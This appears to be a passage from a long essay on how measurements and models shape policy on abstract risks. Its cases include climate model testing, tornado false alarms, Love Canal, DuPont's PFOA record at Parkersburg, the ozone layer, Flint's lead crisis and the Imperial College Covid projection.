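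The cabinet's nitrogen plan may not survive. *Nitrogen law falls short for farmers but may help housebuilding* (Gore-Langton, 2026) notes that the minority cabinet needs opposition votes, and Nieuws.nl's *Kabinet wil eerder kleine stikstofuitstoot vergunningvrij* reports that legal experts fear a court will strike down the threshold. The government's environmental assessment agency expects more than half of the sensitive area to remain above its critical value in 2035, according to a summary of its analysis in Blik op Nieuws' *Ambitieus kabinetspakket brengt nieuw stikstofdoel binnen bereik*. Emissions figures are also largely calculated, and the Hordijk committee put the uncertainty in the national ammonia total at 31%. The state would still judge farmers by a model, but by one with inputs they can control, such as the number of cows.

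### Temperature records need models too

The historian Paul Edwards argues in *A Vast Machine* (2010) that people who want data instead of models are asking for something that does not exist, at least for the whole planet. Europe has many weather stations, but Antarctica and the oceans have few. Over the past century, weather services have moved and replaced their thermometers and changed the time of day they read them. To calculate a global temperature, scientists have to correct for these changes and fill in the gaps, and both steps require models. Satellites cover the whole planet, but they record radiation, which scientists need another model to convert into temperatures.

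In the 1990s, critics of climate models cited satellite records in which the lower atmosphere had hardly warmed as observational evidence against the models. Other researchers found that the analysts had not properly allowed for the satellites' sinking and drifting orbits. The corrected records showed clear warming, although some disagreement with the models remains in the tropics.

Edwards's argument counts against rejecting all models, because anyone who did so consistently would also have to reject the thermometer record. It does not show that all models are equally reliable. Scientists can test a method for filling gaps in the record by hiding a station's readings and trying to predict them, but they cannot test a projection for 2100 this way because those readings do not exist yet.

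One way to test a model is to compare its old projections with what happened. Hausfather, Drake and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, did this for 17 projections of global temperature published between 1970 and 2007. Ten matched the observed temperatures within the margins of error. Four projected too much warming and three too little.

A projection can miss because the model gets the climate wrong, or because its makers guessed wrongly how much greenhouse gas people would emit. To separate the two, Hausfather and colleagues also compared how much warming each model produced for a given change in the planet's energy balance. By that test, 14 of the 17 projections were consistent with observations. James Hansen's 1988 middle scenario overestimated warming by about 50%, mainly because he expected more methane and ozone-depleting gases than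 people emitted. His model was about right on how much warming a given amount of gas would cause.

The first score matters as much as the second for policy, because governments have to plan for the warming that actually occurs. Global temperature is also one of the easier things to project, so a good record on it is weak evidence that models can project rainfall in one region. That record also doesn't automatically apply to newer models. In 2022 Hausfather and other climate scientists warned in *Nature* that some of the latest ones project warming that is too fast. Still, some of the past projections were too high and others too low, so routinely cutting every one by a third would probably have made them less accurate overall.

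### When nine warnings in ten are false

Even an unreliable warning can be worth acting on if the stakes are high enough. On average, a precaution pays when

Probability of harm × loss avoided > cost of the precaution

Under what forecasters call the cost-loss rule, a warning is worth acting on if the probability that it is right exceeds the cost of acting divided by the loss avoided. Suppose a water company receives ten warnings, each from a model that flags a different well as contaminated. Replacing a well costs $2 million and, if the well is contaminated, avoids $50 million of harm. The company knows that nine of the warnings are false, but not which nine. Replacing all ten wells would cost $20 million, while ignoring the warnings would lead to $50 million of harm. Acting on every warning therefore saves $30 million, even though nine of the ten replacements are unnecessary. The break-even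 probability is 4% ($2 million divided by $50 million), and each warning has a 10% chance of being right.

Suppose the company's engineers think there is an even chance that the model is worthless. That halves the probability for each well to 5%, but replacing the wells still pays. The engineers can therefore discount the warning and still have reason to act on it. Ignoring it would make sense only if they were more than 60% sure that the model was worthless.

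In practice the company would first pay for a laboratory test, which costs far less than a well. The rule matters most where no such test exists, but it can be abused there. Anyone who claims a large enough loss can justify almost any expense, however small the probability. The National Research Council noted that extreme estimates of very uncertain risks are difficult to refute, so the probability has to rest on some evidence. The rule also ignores who bears the burden. A Dutch farmer who has to give up cows so that heathland can recover and builders can get permits may object even if the calculation supports the measure.

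### What false alarms do to trust

The example assumes that the company treats the tenth warning like the first. Suppose instead that its chance of acting starts at 100% and falls by ten percentage points after each false alarm. If the real warning is equally likely to come at any point in the series, the company has only a 55% chance of acting on it.

Some of the best evidence on the effects of real false alarms comes from American tornado warnings, about three-quarters of which have been false. Simmons and Sutter (2009) found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where false alarms had recently been more common. A rise of one standard deviation in the false alarm rate was associated with 12 to 29% more deaths. Trainor and colleagues (2015) found that people in counties with more false alarms were less likely to take shelter or otherwise protect themselves. However, people's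 impressions of how often warnings were false bore little relation to the actual rate.

False alarms don't always make people discount the next warning. Dow and Cutter (1998) surveyed residents of South Carolina after two hurricanes in 1996 had prompted evacuation orders there and then struck North Carolina instead. The first false alarm had little influence on whether people left the second time. Residents could see on the news that the storm had hit somebody else, which may have made the false alarm feel more like a narrow escape than a mistake.

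LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) ran an experiment in which people used forecasts to decide whether to pay for treating roads against ice. Participants who received many false alarms trusted the forecasts less and made worse decisions. Cutting the number of false alarms slightly did not help much, but adding the probability of freezing to the advice did. If people know that a warning has a one in ten chance of being right, they should expect about nine false alarms in every ten such warnings, and the forecaster has not misled them.

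People often cannot tell whether a warning about an abstract risk was a false alarm. If the company replaces a well and nobody falls ill, the model may have been wrong or the precaution may have worked, so critics can easily present a success as a false alarm. But an agency cannot protect its reputation just by warning less, since in Cumbria it was false reassurance that destroyed trust.

### How to recognise a tested model

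Most people can't check a model's equations, but they can find out how others have tested it. The most useful evidence is how its past predictions turned out, provided they could have failed. Projections of global temperature do fairly well on this test. A model of something new, such as an unfamiliar virus or a much more capable AI system, has few past predictions to check.

It also helps to know whether scientists tested the model on the kind of case people now use it for. Scientists had studied caesium on clay, and a Cumbrian farmer who asked about this could have pointed out that he farmed on peat. The Dutch model was sound for the country as a whole but not for a single hectare. An outsider can spot mismatches like these more easily than a mathematical error, because they concern familiar things such as soils, places and distances.

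Agreement from someone who wanted a different answer, like the dairy fund, is strong evidence. Willingness to admit error is weaker evidence, since a candid scientist can still have a bad model, but it is much better evidence than confidence, which the British ministry had plenty of. Nisbet describes how the Cumbrian farmers came to trust scientists from a nearby research institute who spoke plainly about what they didn't know, but never stopped distrusting central government.

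The risk figure for the invented town with solvent in its water meets these standards poorly, because nobody has been able to check it at the dose residents receive. A resident could reasonably doubt that the water will cause 20 cancers. She might still want the company to switch to a clean well if it has one, because that would cost very little.

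## Why does a known risk so often wait for a disaster before policy changes?

In 1984 the chemical company DuPont found PFOA, a type of PFAS it used to make Teflon, in tap water near its plant outside Parkersburg, West Virginia. The EPA did not set an enforceable national limit for PFOA in drinking water until 2024. Governments acted much faster on Love Canal, a neighbourhood of Niagara Falls built around a chemical dump. New York State declared a health emergency there in August 1978, and by the end of 1980 the United States had a national law for cleaning up such sites, although nobody had shown that the dump had made anyone ill.

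DuPont's scientists understood their own measurements, so people's trouble with numbers cannot explain the forty-year delay. Political scientists have two other explanations: the public and governments can attend to only a few problems at a time, and those who would have to pay for prevention resist it.

### Alarm, then boredom

Downs (1972), in *Up and Down with Ecology*, argued that Americans' sense of crisis depends less on real conditions than on a regular cycle of rising interest followed by boredom. He divided this issue-attention cycle into five stages. In the pre-problem stage, some experts are alarmed but most people take no notice. The second stage, which often follows a dramatic event, combines public alarm with euphoric confidence that the country can solve the problem. In the third, people realise how much a solution would cost and that many of them benefit from the problem's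 causes. Interest gradually declines in the fourth, and by the post-problem stage another issue has taken its place.

Downs thought conditions were often worse before the public became alarmed than by the time it did. He also expected interest in the environment to fade more slowly than interest in most issues, partly because people could see the pollution and had companies to blame. The first reason does not apply to a tasteless solvent in the groundwater, which people cannot see.

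He based the cycle on his own impressions. Peters and Hogwood (1985), in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, tested it by counting 2,071 occasions between 1933 and 1982 when the US government created, replaced or abolished a federal organisation. This activity had a clear peak in almost every policy area. In 11 of the 12 areas that appeared in Gallup's question about the most important problem, it peaked in the same decade as public concern or in the next one.

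In the five areas where Peters and Hogwood could make the comparison, though, activity was still 66% higher on average after the peak than before it. Five areas is a small sample, and a new agency may achieve nothing. But the result fits Downs's view that agencies and programmes outlast the enthusiasm that created them. Brief attention can therefore matter for decades if a law passes before it fades.

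### What has to be ready

The political scientist John Kingdon tried to explain when policy changes in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). He described three largely independent streams of activity in government. The problem stream consists of conditions policymakers might come to see as problems. In the policy stream, specialists work on proposals, often years before anyone asks for them. The strongest proposals are well thought out and easy to put into practice, according to Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026). The politics stream includes elections, lobbying and changes in the public mood. When the three streams come together, a window opens briefly, and advocates can push their proposal through.

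Statistics can bring a problem to policymakers' notice, but Kingdon thought statistics usually needed a push. That push may come from a crisis, a powerful symbol or a policymaker's personal experience, according to *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021). Kingdon called such a crisis a focusing event. Thomas Birkland later narrowed the term to events that are sudden, fairly rare, and either harmful or revealing of a possible harm. The harm must be concentrated in one place or group, and the public and policymakers must learn of the event at almost the same time.

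Groundwater contamination meets few of these conditions. It builds up over years, and a laboratory or a company may know about it long before anyone else does.

### Love Canal and the Superfund law

Hooker Chemical dumped about 21,800 tons of waste in an abandoned canal trench between 1942 and 1953, according to *Cancer Incidence among Former Love Canal Residents* (Gensburg, Pantea and colleagues, 2009). A school opened next to the covered trench in 1954. Residents reported chemical smells, small explosions and fires, but the site remained in Downs's pre-problem stage, in which a problem exists but has not yet drawn much public attention, until heavy rain in 1976 and 1977 raised the water table and brought some of the waste to the surface. Investigators then found volatile chemicals in the air of nearby basements.

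On 2 August 1978 the state health commissioner, Robert Whalen, declared an emergency and ordered pregnant women and children under two to leave. Five days later President Carter declared the first federal emergency over a man-made environmental disaster. His declaration released money to move 239 families from the two rings of houses closest to the dump, according to the Levin Center's *Portrait in Oversight Love Canal* (2022).

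The state called its report on the site a "Public Health Time Bomb" and wrote of "great and imminent peril". The second phrase came from a state law passed that June, which required the commissioner to find such a peril before using his emergency powers. The declaration also supported the request for federal disaster money. That money was for emergencies, so officials had to describe decades of slow seepage as a sudden one. Five medical scientists led by Lewis Thomas (1980), who reviewed the affair for the governor, thought this did not justify frightening people so badly.

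Families outside the two rings had to stay. Lois Gibbs, a mother of two sick children, led them in the Love Canal Homeowners Association. Several hundred families joined within 48 hours, and the association eventually represented more than 90% of the area's residents, according to the Levin Center.

In January 1980 a company working for EPA took blood from 36 residents and classed 11 as having abnormal chromosomes. It reported that the residents were at increased risk of cancer, miscarriages and children with birth defects. But the company had tested no comparison group, so nobody could tell whether 11 out of 36 was unusual. Some of these abnormalities also occur in healthy people and in people who have had measles. When the results came out that May, angry residents held two EPA officials in the association's office for several hours. On 21 May EPA and the state announced a temporary relocation.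 The two evacuations together moved more than 900 families, according to *Love Canal*, a history by the Center for Health, Environment & Justice, the campaign group Gibbs later founded.

In October the governor's panel reported that nobody had demonstrated any acute illness from the chemicals, and that studies had neither established nor ruled out chronic effects. The panel called the chromosome study a disservice to the residents. It also criticised the cancer researcher Beverly Paigen's survey of miscarriages and birth defects. She replied in Time's *Another look at Love Canal* that her survey was only preliminary.

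Later studies, which had comparison groups, also found little. One found no more chromosome damage in Love Canal residents than in people from another neighbourhood in the county. Gensburg and colleagues followed 5,052 former residents and counted 304 cancers between 1979 and 1996, about 5% fewer than expected from rates in the rest of the state outside New York City. Kidney and bladder cancers were both more than 40% above expectation, but this could easily be due to chance. In *Mortality among Former Love Canal Residents*, Gensburg, Pantea and colleagues (2008) found no difference in overall death rates. The group was small and had moved away from the dump, so the studies could have missed real harm.

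Congress could see that chemical dumps were leaking without proof that they had made anyone ill. According to *The Love Canal Story Is Not Finished* (Clapp, 2009), Love Canal and similar evacuations elsewhere led to the hearings that produced the Superfund law. In Kingdon's terms, the evacuations supplied the problem. A policy was ready because the Carter administration had sent Congress a bill in June 1979 that built on existing arrangements for oil spills. Politics created a deadline when the Republicans won the presidency and the Senate in November 1980, leaving supporters only a few weeks to pass a law before the new Congress took over. To pass it, they accepted a fund of $1.6 billion, well below the $4.1 billion in an earlier Senate bill, and gave up compensation for people whom the waste had made ill. On 11 December, Carter signed the law, which drew most of its money from taxes on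 oil and chemical companies.

### Most disasters change little

Love Canal is famous because a law followed, so it is weak evidence of how often disasters lead to new policy. *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change* (Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues, 2021) covered 85 countries, whether or not they had made reforms, and compared the floods, storms and other natural disasters each suffered in 2007–2011 with later changes in its policies for reducing disaster risk. Countries with more frequent or more severe disasters than usual did not improve their policies more than others, and if anything improved them slightly less. For example, disaster deaths were nearly three times the long-term national average in Australia and less than half of it in Canada, yet policy hardly changed in either country.

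One weakness is that the governments graded their own policies on a five-point scale, and a government may give itself lower scores just after a bad flood. One important reform may also not show up in a national average. Still, if disasters regularly led to reform, some sign of it should have appeared across 85 countries.

Birkland's *After Disaster* compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. His *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (1998) found that most focusing events changed which issues dominated the agenda, but that organised groups then tried either to widen the debate or to contain it. A disaster without an organised group behind it can therefore dominate the news for a week without producing a proposal for legislators to vote on.

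Nearly everything favoured policy change after the Exxon Valdez oil spill of 1989. The cause was obvious, environmental groups were already organised, and Congress had been arguing over oil-spill bills for years. It passed the Oil Pollution Act in 1990. American school shootings also get enormous attention, but DeLeo and colleagues note that they seldom change policy, because rival groups fill the debate with their own accounts of the problem and its solution. They also cite research suggesting that one event is rarely enough, and that opportunities to change policy arise as experience accumulates. In 1980, Congress had to consider both Love Canal and a warehouse of chemical waste that had exploded and burned in Elizabeth, New Jersey, that April.

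A ready proposal, an organised group and an agreed cause therefore seem to help a great deal. But the evidence comes mostly from case studies, and researchers who already know that a law passed can usually find a proposal that was ready for it.

### Who pays and who benefits

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson argued that a few people with a lot at stake organise more easily than many people with a little at stake each. Suppose the solvent in the invented town comes from a factory that could stop the leak for $10 million, and that clean water is worth $1,000 to each of the 20,000 residents. Stopping the leak would be worth $20 million to the residents, twice its cost. But the factory's owner could sensibly spend millions on lawyers and lobbyists to avoid paying for it. No resident would spend more than $1,000, and each could do nothing and still get clean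 water if the neighbours did the work.

The political scientist James Q. Wilson (1980) thought that laws that impose costs on a few and benefit many pass mainly when a skilled campaigner or politician stirs up the public, often with the help of a scandal or crisis. If he was right, disasters matter partly because they temporarily make up for the political weakness of the people who would benefit. Those people are weaker still when the risk is abstract, because they may not know they have anything to gain.

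### What DuPont knew at Parkersburg

DuPont began using PFOA, also called C8, at its Washington Works plant in 1951. Nathaniel Rich's *The Lawyer Who Became DuPont's Worst Nightmare* (2016) draws on internal documents from lawsuits to describe what the company learned about the chemical. In 1961 company toxicologists found that PFOA could enlarge the livers of rats and rabbits. In the 1970s DuPont found high concentrations in its workers' blood. In 1981 3M, which manufactured the chemical and supplied it to DuPont, reported birth defects in rats. DuPont then checked seven babies born to women who worked with Teflon and found eye defects in two, but did not publish the result. Seven births are far too few to establish a cause, but the finding would have been a good reason to study more.

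By 1984 DuPont knew that PFOA had reached the local water supply. In 1991 its scientists set an internal limit of 1 ppb for drinking water, and the same year the company measured about three times that level in one district's water. It did not tell the district's customers, who first heard of PFOA in 2000, in a letter from the district that described the concentrations as low and not a health risk.

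The documents came to light because Wilbur Tennant, a farmer whose cattle were dying beside a DuPont landfill, hired the lawyer Robert Bilott. Bilott sued in 1999 and obtained more than 100,000 pages of company records. In 2001 he sent EPA a summary nearly a thousand pages long, and residents brought a class action. EPA accused DuPont of illegally withholding information about PFOA's risks, and in 2005 the company settled for $16.5 million without admitting liability. According to Rich, the settlement was less than 2% of what DuPont earned from PFOA that year.

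Luigi Zingales and Roy Shapira (2017) concluded from the documents that continuing to pollute had been rational for DuPont, though very harmful to society. A company in this position can apply the cost-loss rule to itself. If prevention costs $10 million, a lawsuit would cost $60 million, and the chance of discovery is one in ten, doing nothing saves an expected $4 million. Keeping the measurements secret lowers the chance of discovery, which makes prevention look like an even worse investment.

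The class action led to an unusually good health study. In a settlement reached in 2004, DuPont and the residents agreed to let three independent epidemiologists, known as the C8 Science Panel, decide which diseases had a "probable link" to PFOA, meaning one that was more likely than not. DuPont could not then dispute in court that PFOA can cause those diseases, and residents gave up the right to sue over any others.

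The residents' lawyers used settlement money to pay people $400 each to fill in a questionnaire and give blood, and about 69,000 took part in 2005 and 2006. Because there were so many participants and their exposures varied so much, the researchers had a much better chance of detecting an effect than they would have had in a town of 20,000 where everyone drank the same water. They could also check their estimates of past exposure against the PFOA in participants' blood. In 2011 and 2012 the panel reported probable links to kidney cancer, testicular cancer, thyroid disease, high cholesterol, ulcerative colitis and high blood pressure in pregnancy. It found no probable link to most of the other diseases it examined. In 2017 DuPont and a company it had spun off agreed to pay $671 million to settle about 3,550 personal injury cases.

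### Doubt, and studies nobody pays for

DuPont mainly kept quiet, but the tobacco industry could not, because research linking smoking to cancer was already public in the early 1950s. *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), by Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway, describes how cigarette companies responded by paying for research into other causes of cancer, publicising scientists who disagreed with the main findings, and repeatedly asking for more proof. A tobacco executive wrote in 1969 that "doubt is our product." The book shows that a small group of prominent American physicists, some of whom had worked with the tobacco industry, later used similar arguments against the evidence on acid rain, the ozone layer and global warming.

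People who manufacture doubt about a risk exaggerate real uncertainties. Estimates of the risk from low doses are an easy target because nobody has observed the effects directly, and an honest toxicologist will say so. Journalists can spread the doubt by trying to be fair. Boykoff and Boykoff (2004) found that 53% of the articles they sampled from leading American newspapers between 1988 and 2002 gave roughly equal attention to human and natural causes of global warming, long after most climate scientists had concluded that people were contributing substantially.

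The documents in *Merchants of Doubt* are strong evidence of what the campaigners intended, but weaker evidence of how much they delayed policy. The same group lost the argument over the ozone layer. Oreskes and Conway think many of the group's members acted less for money than from a Cold War belief that environmental regulation was a step towards socialism.

Doubt is easier to maintain if nobody does the research that could settle the question. Scott Frickel, David Hess and colleagues (2010) use the term "undone science" for research that communities or campaigners want but that is unfunded, incomplete or ignored. American chemical law discouraged such research for decades. A 1976 act let about 62,000 chemicals stay on the market without new tests. Companies had to tell EPA if they learned of a substantial risk, but a company that had never looked for risks had nothing to report. By 2005,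 according to GAO, EPA had required tests for fewer than 200 of those chemicals.

Research can also go undone without anyone trying to prevent it. In 1978 New York asked EPA to pay for health studies at Love Canal, including chromosome tests. EPA refused, but less than two years later it paid for a badly designed study of 36 people. The governor's panel blamed poor coordination.

### If everyone knew

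If secrecy and manufactured doubt are the main cause of delay, policy should change soon after the public learns everything that companies and scientists know about a risk. If the main cause is limited attention, the delay would continue even then, because legislators would have no more time than before and other problems would still compete for it.

EPA's own staff, who come close to being a fully informed public, ranked indoor air pollution as a high health risk in 1987, yet the agency kept spending according to existing laws and programmes. Companies with something to hide can hardly explain that. They also don't explain the weak response to natural disasters in 85 countries, where everyone knew about the floods and storms, although property developers may well resist limits on where they can build. At Camp Lejeune, officials with no product to protect left contaminated wells open for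 more than two years after a laboratory had warned them.

Public attention is not enough to change policy either. Americans discuss school shootings intensely for days, but organised groups that disagree about guns can still block a law. Olson's argument also applies when people are fully informed, because a resident who knows exactly what clean water is worth can still leave the campaigning to the neighbours.

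Love Canal and the 1980 election largely explain when Congress passed the Superfund law, but not why it dropped compensation for victims, which the chemical industry had opposed.

Disclosure changed a good deal at Parkersburg. DuPont paid for filters, and in 2006 it and seven other companies agreed with EPA to phase out PFOA by 2015. But a national limit on PFOA in tap water came 23 years after Bilott wrote to EPA and 12 years after the Science Panel finished. Secrecy cannot explain that delay. By then, much of the cost of a limit would fall on water suppliers, which had not made the chemical but would have to filter it out. Two of their associations challenged the rule in court within months.

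## When have measurements and models moved policy?

In 1978 the United States banned most aerosol sprays that used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), although nobody had yet observed the damage to the ozone layer that two chemists had predicted. The ban suggests that governments don't always wait for a disaster before acting on abstract risks. Three other cases seem to show the same thing: a survey of radioactivity in children's teeth before the nuclear test ban of 1963, blood tests in Flint, Michigan, and a Covid-19 projection that British newspapers credited with changing the government's mind. Measurements or models mattered in every case, though the tooth survey and the Covid-19 projection often get more credit than the record supports.

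### Strontium-90 in baby teeth

Open-air nuclear tests release strontium-90, a radioactive metal that the body treats much like calcium. Fallout from tests in Nevada blew east, landed on pastures and reached children's bones and teeth through milk (UNC Gillings School of Global Public Health, *Cold War cache of 100,000 baby teeth provides unique opportunity*). In the late 1950s the Greater St. Louis Committee for Nuclear Information, a group of scientists and residents, realised that baby teeth would preserve a record of this exposure and that children would give them up willingly. Schools, churches, dentists and scout groups helped collect about 320,000 teeth (Alvarez and Mangano, 2022).

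The best-known result is that St. Louis children born in 1963 had about 50 times as much strontium-90 in their teeth as those born in 1950, a figure given in *Incisors in the heartland*, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' account of the survey and the test ban. This result cannot have influenced the 1963 treaty. Children usually start losing their baby teeth at about six, so nobody could have collected teeth from the 1963 group until the end of the decade. Politicians in 1963 had the much less dramatic preliminary results from 1961, which showed that strontium-90 in baby teeth had almost tripled since testing began, according to *Baby Tooth Survey*, an entry on Kris Yotam's wiki.

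Claims about the survey's influence vary widely. According to *Atomic Anxiety and the Tooth Fairy* (The Appendix, 2014), the project "ultimately persuaded" President Kennedy to sign the treaty. Alvarez and Mangano claim only that the results played an important role in its ratification. There is some direct evidence for their claim, because Eric Reiss, a physician at Washington University in St. Louis, presented the results to the Senate in support of the treaty. But the Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19, and it would have failed only if at least 15 senators had switched sides.

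Negotiators had other reasons to reach an agreement. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had frightened both superpowers. Their talks had long stalled over how to check for secret underground tests, so they banned tests everywhere except underground, which let their armed forces keep testing. Alvarez and Mangano acknowledge that the treaty did not slow the nuclear buildup. The treaty needed the consent of the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev as much as Kennedy's, and Khrushchev had no obvious reason to care about measurements of teeth from Missouri.

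Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *St. Louis Baby Tooth* says Kennedy cited the survey's findings when he signed the treaty. In his televised speech on the treaty that July, he did not name the survey, but he spoke of children with cancer in their bones. He conceded that their number might seem statistically small compared with natural health hazards, but said of fallout that "this is not a natural health hazard, and it is not a statistical issue." This is close to Sandman's argument about outrage. Kennedy thought people should object to fallout because somebody had caused it, even if the estimated number of victims was small.

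The survey probably made that argument easier for parents to accept because it had found the contaminant in children like their own, though it had not shown that anyone was ill. Researchers at Harvard are now using the surviving teeth to study the donors' health, more than sixty years later.

### The ozone layer before and after the hole

In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland predicted that CFCs, which manufacturers used in spray cans and refrigerators, would thin the ozone layer. CFCs are so stable that almost nothing breaks them down near the ground. They drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light splits them and releases chlorine, which then reacts with ozone:

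Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom comes out of the second reaction unchanged and can attack another ozone molecule, so one atom can destroy many thousands. With less ozone overhead, more ultraviolet light reaches the ground and more people get skin cancer. In 1974 all this was inferred from laboratory chemistry. The companies that made CFCs called it an unproven theory, and they were right that nobody had measured any ozone loss.

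Many Americans stopped buying the sprays anyway, and sales had fallen steeply by the time the federal government banned non-essential CFC aerosols in 1978. Shoppers could switch to a roll-on deodorant or a pump spray, and manufacturers could fill their cans with hydrocarbon gases, which were cheaper than CFCs. So even mild concern was enough to change what people bought.

Policy was slower where the alternatives were worse. Industry kept using CFCs in refrigerators, air conditioners and foams, and as solvents, and by the mid-1980s world production was growing again. The scientific estimates don't explain this pattern very well. In 1976 the US National Academy of Sciences estimated that CFCs would eventually destroy about 7% of the ozone layer. Its estimate rose to more than 16% in 1979, then fell to between 2 and 4% in 1984. The highest estimate came a year after the aerosol ban, but the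 government did not extend the ban to other uses.

In May 1985, Joseph Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by more than a third. No model had predicted this, because the models left out reactions that take place on ice clouds in the polar winter. Scientists then argued for two years about whether chlorine or a change in the winds was to blame. In September 1987, governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required them to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. Scientists had just flown a research aircraft through the ozone hole to find its cause, but they did not announce their results, which pointed strongly to chlorine, until about two weeks after the signing.

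Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later wrote that the treaty rested on theories about future dangers and that no measurable evidence of damage existed at the time. He had reason to stress the diplomats' foresight, and the hole very likely made some difference. Before it was discovered, governments had agreed only on a convention that promised research and cooperation. The hole was an unusual focusing event, because it was an observed loss over a continent with no permanent residents, and nobody could point to a person it had harmed.

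Industry also changed its position. In 1986 DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, dropped its opposition to international limits. American companies expected more regulation at home and preferred rules that would also bind their European competitors. DuPont thought it could develop substitutes for refrigeration within several years if regulation created a market for them. Cheap substitutes explain the American ban of 1978 well, but in 1987 governments had to count on substitutes that nobody was selling yet. They could tighten the rules later if those substitutes worked. According to *The Skeptics vs. the Ozone Hole*, they adopted four amendments in the 1990s to speed up the phase-out, while peak ozone losses in the Antarctic spring reached 70%.

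In *Knowledge, ignorance and the popular culture*, the sociologist Sheldon Ungar (2000) asked why the public became concerned about the ozone hole but not about climate change. He argued that the ozone hole had two things climate change lacked. The first was "bridging metaphors", images from popular culture that make an unfamiliar process easy to picture. Science fiction had already shown people what happens when a shield is pierced and rays come through. The second was what he called a "hot crisis", a sense of immediate and concrete risk that mattered in everyday life, for instance when people went out in the sun.

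This explains well why people talked about ozone in the late 1980s, but not why they had given up their spray cans a decade before anyone knew of a hole. People also remembered the image better than the science. Mètode's *Is there a hole in the ozone layer of your climate change?* points out that many people believe the ozone hole causes climate change by letting in more of the sun's heat. Comparing ozone with climate change in this way also confuses how easy a problem is to picture with how expensive it is to fix. A small number of chemical companies made CFCs, and people could replace spray cans with products such as roll-on deodorant, whereas nearly everyone burned coal, oil or gas, and power stations had no such simple substitute.

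### Brown water and blood tests in Flint

In Flint, residents noticed something was wrong long before officials accepted it. On 25 April 2014 the city stopped buying water from Lake Huron and began using the Flint River to save money, according to *Elevated Blood Lead Levels in Flint, Michigan*. The treatment plant did not add chemicals to control corrosion, so the water ate into the pipes. Residents brought bottles of brown water to public meetings and complained of rashes, but officials told them the water was safe to drink. That October, General Motors stopped using it at its engine plant because it was rusting parts. In March 2015 the city council voted to return to the old supply, but Flint's state-appointed emergency manager refused.

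The brown colour came mostly from iron. Lead dissolved in water has no colour or taste, so residents could see that their pipes were corroding but not that their children were drinking lead. LeeAnne Walters got the city to test her tap in early 2015, and the water contained 104 ppb of lead, about seven times the level at which federal rules require a water system to act. Officials blamed the plumbing inside her house, although it was plastic. According to CityLab (2016), one of her young twins had 6.5 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood.

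Results from one house and one child are easy to explain away, as officials at Camp Lejeune did with their first high readings. Walters contacted Marc Edwards, an engineer at Virginia Tech, whose team sent test kits to about 300 homes that summer. More than one in ten of the returned samples were above the federal level. The state disputed these results too.

On 24 September 2015 the paediatrician Mona Hanna-Attisha presented an analysis of blood tests that Flint's children had already had. The final version, *Elevated blood lead levels in children associated with the Flint drinking water* (Hanna-Attisha, LaChance and colleagues, 2016), compared children under five in 2013, before the city switched its water source, with those in 2015, after the switch. The share with at least 5 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood had risen from 2.4% to 4.9%. The increase was largest in disadvantaged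 neighbourhoods, and there was no significant change outside the city.

No parent or doctor could have noticed this increase unaided. If a clinic tested 1,000 children before the switch and another 1,000 after it, at these rates it would expect 24 high results before and 49 after, mostly in children with no obvious symptoms. The standard deviation of the difference is only about 8, so an increase of 25 is very unlikely to be chance. As with childhood leukaemia in Woburn, the increase stood out because high results were rare before it. The comparison with children outside Flint also made it hard to blame a wider trend.

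State officials at first rejected Hanna-Attisha's figures, then rechecked their own data and found the same pattern. The city went back to Lake Huron water on 16 October, about three weeks after the blood results. Residents had been complaining for almost 18 months. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention later analysed 9,422 tests and also found a significantly higher share of elevated results after the switch away from Lake Huron water, according to *Blood Lead Levels Among Children Aged <6 Years*.

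The measurements were decisive in the end, but only because residents had persisted. Brown water led Walters to ask for a test and people across the city to volunteer for Edwards. Many people in Flint were poor, most were Black, and their elected council had lost the power to choose their water, so officials who saw the bottles of brown water could ignore them at little political risk. A hospital's figures were harder to ignore. Even so, the data did not settle who should pay to repair the damage. *Citizen Scientists and the Lessons of Flint* quotes Senator John Cornyn of Texas, who in February 2016 opposed adding to the federal deficit for "what is a local and state problem." Congress approved money for Flint's pipes that December.

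### The Imperial projection and the Italian hospitals

On 16 March 2020 a team led by the epidemiologist Neil Ferguson at Imperial College London published its ninth report on Covid-19. The report compared mitigation, which would slow the epidemic and lower its peak, with suppression, which would shrink the epidemic by reducing the number of people each patient infects to below one. It projected that even the best form of mitigation would leave about 250,000 people dead in the UK, according to *Imagining pandemics now, and then*, a historical account. Demand for hospital beds would be many times what the health service could provide.

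That afternoon the prime minister, Boris Johnson, asked people to work from home and avoid pubs, theatres and unnecessary contact. He did not mention the Imperial report, but *Domesticating models* found that newspapers gave it nearly all the credit. Later writers have often agreed. *Mathematical Models for COVID-19 Pandemic*, for example, says the model had "tremendous impact" in both Britain and the United States.

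Ferguson himself gives the report less influence. He told the public inquiry, in *Witness Statement of Professor Neil Ferguson* (2023), that it reflected a decision the government had fundamentally made the day before. Critics have blamed him for the lockdown, so he has a motive to play down his part. But Patrick Vallance, then the government's chief scientific adviser, gives the same date in a statement published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023). He left the meetings of 15 March feeling that the government had decided on a lockdown, even though the measures it announced the next day were only advice.

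The government also already had estimates of mass deaths. The official worst case had been about 500,000 deaths for some time, and the government's modelling committee warned of more than 500,000 in a report of 2 March, according to Eastern Eye. On 5 March the government's scientific advisory group, SAGE, considered a paper by Imperial College (2020) on when to impose restrictions. The government later published it with a note that it described a "reasonable worst case", not a forecast. Channel 4 News (2020) obtained another paper, dated 9 March, in which Ferguson's colleague Steven Riley urged the government to abandon mitigation.

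Ferguson thought officials were treating the projections as unlikely to come true. On 10 March he asked the officials from Downing Street whether they knew what an epidemic with 4,000 to 6,000 deaths a day would feel like. By then, the figure of half a million projected deaths had been in the government's papers for at least a week, and the government had not changed its strategy.

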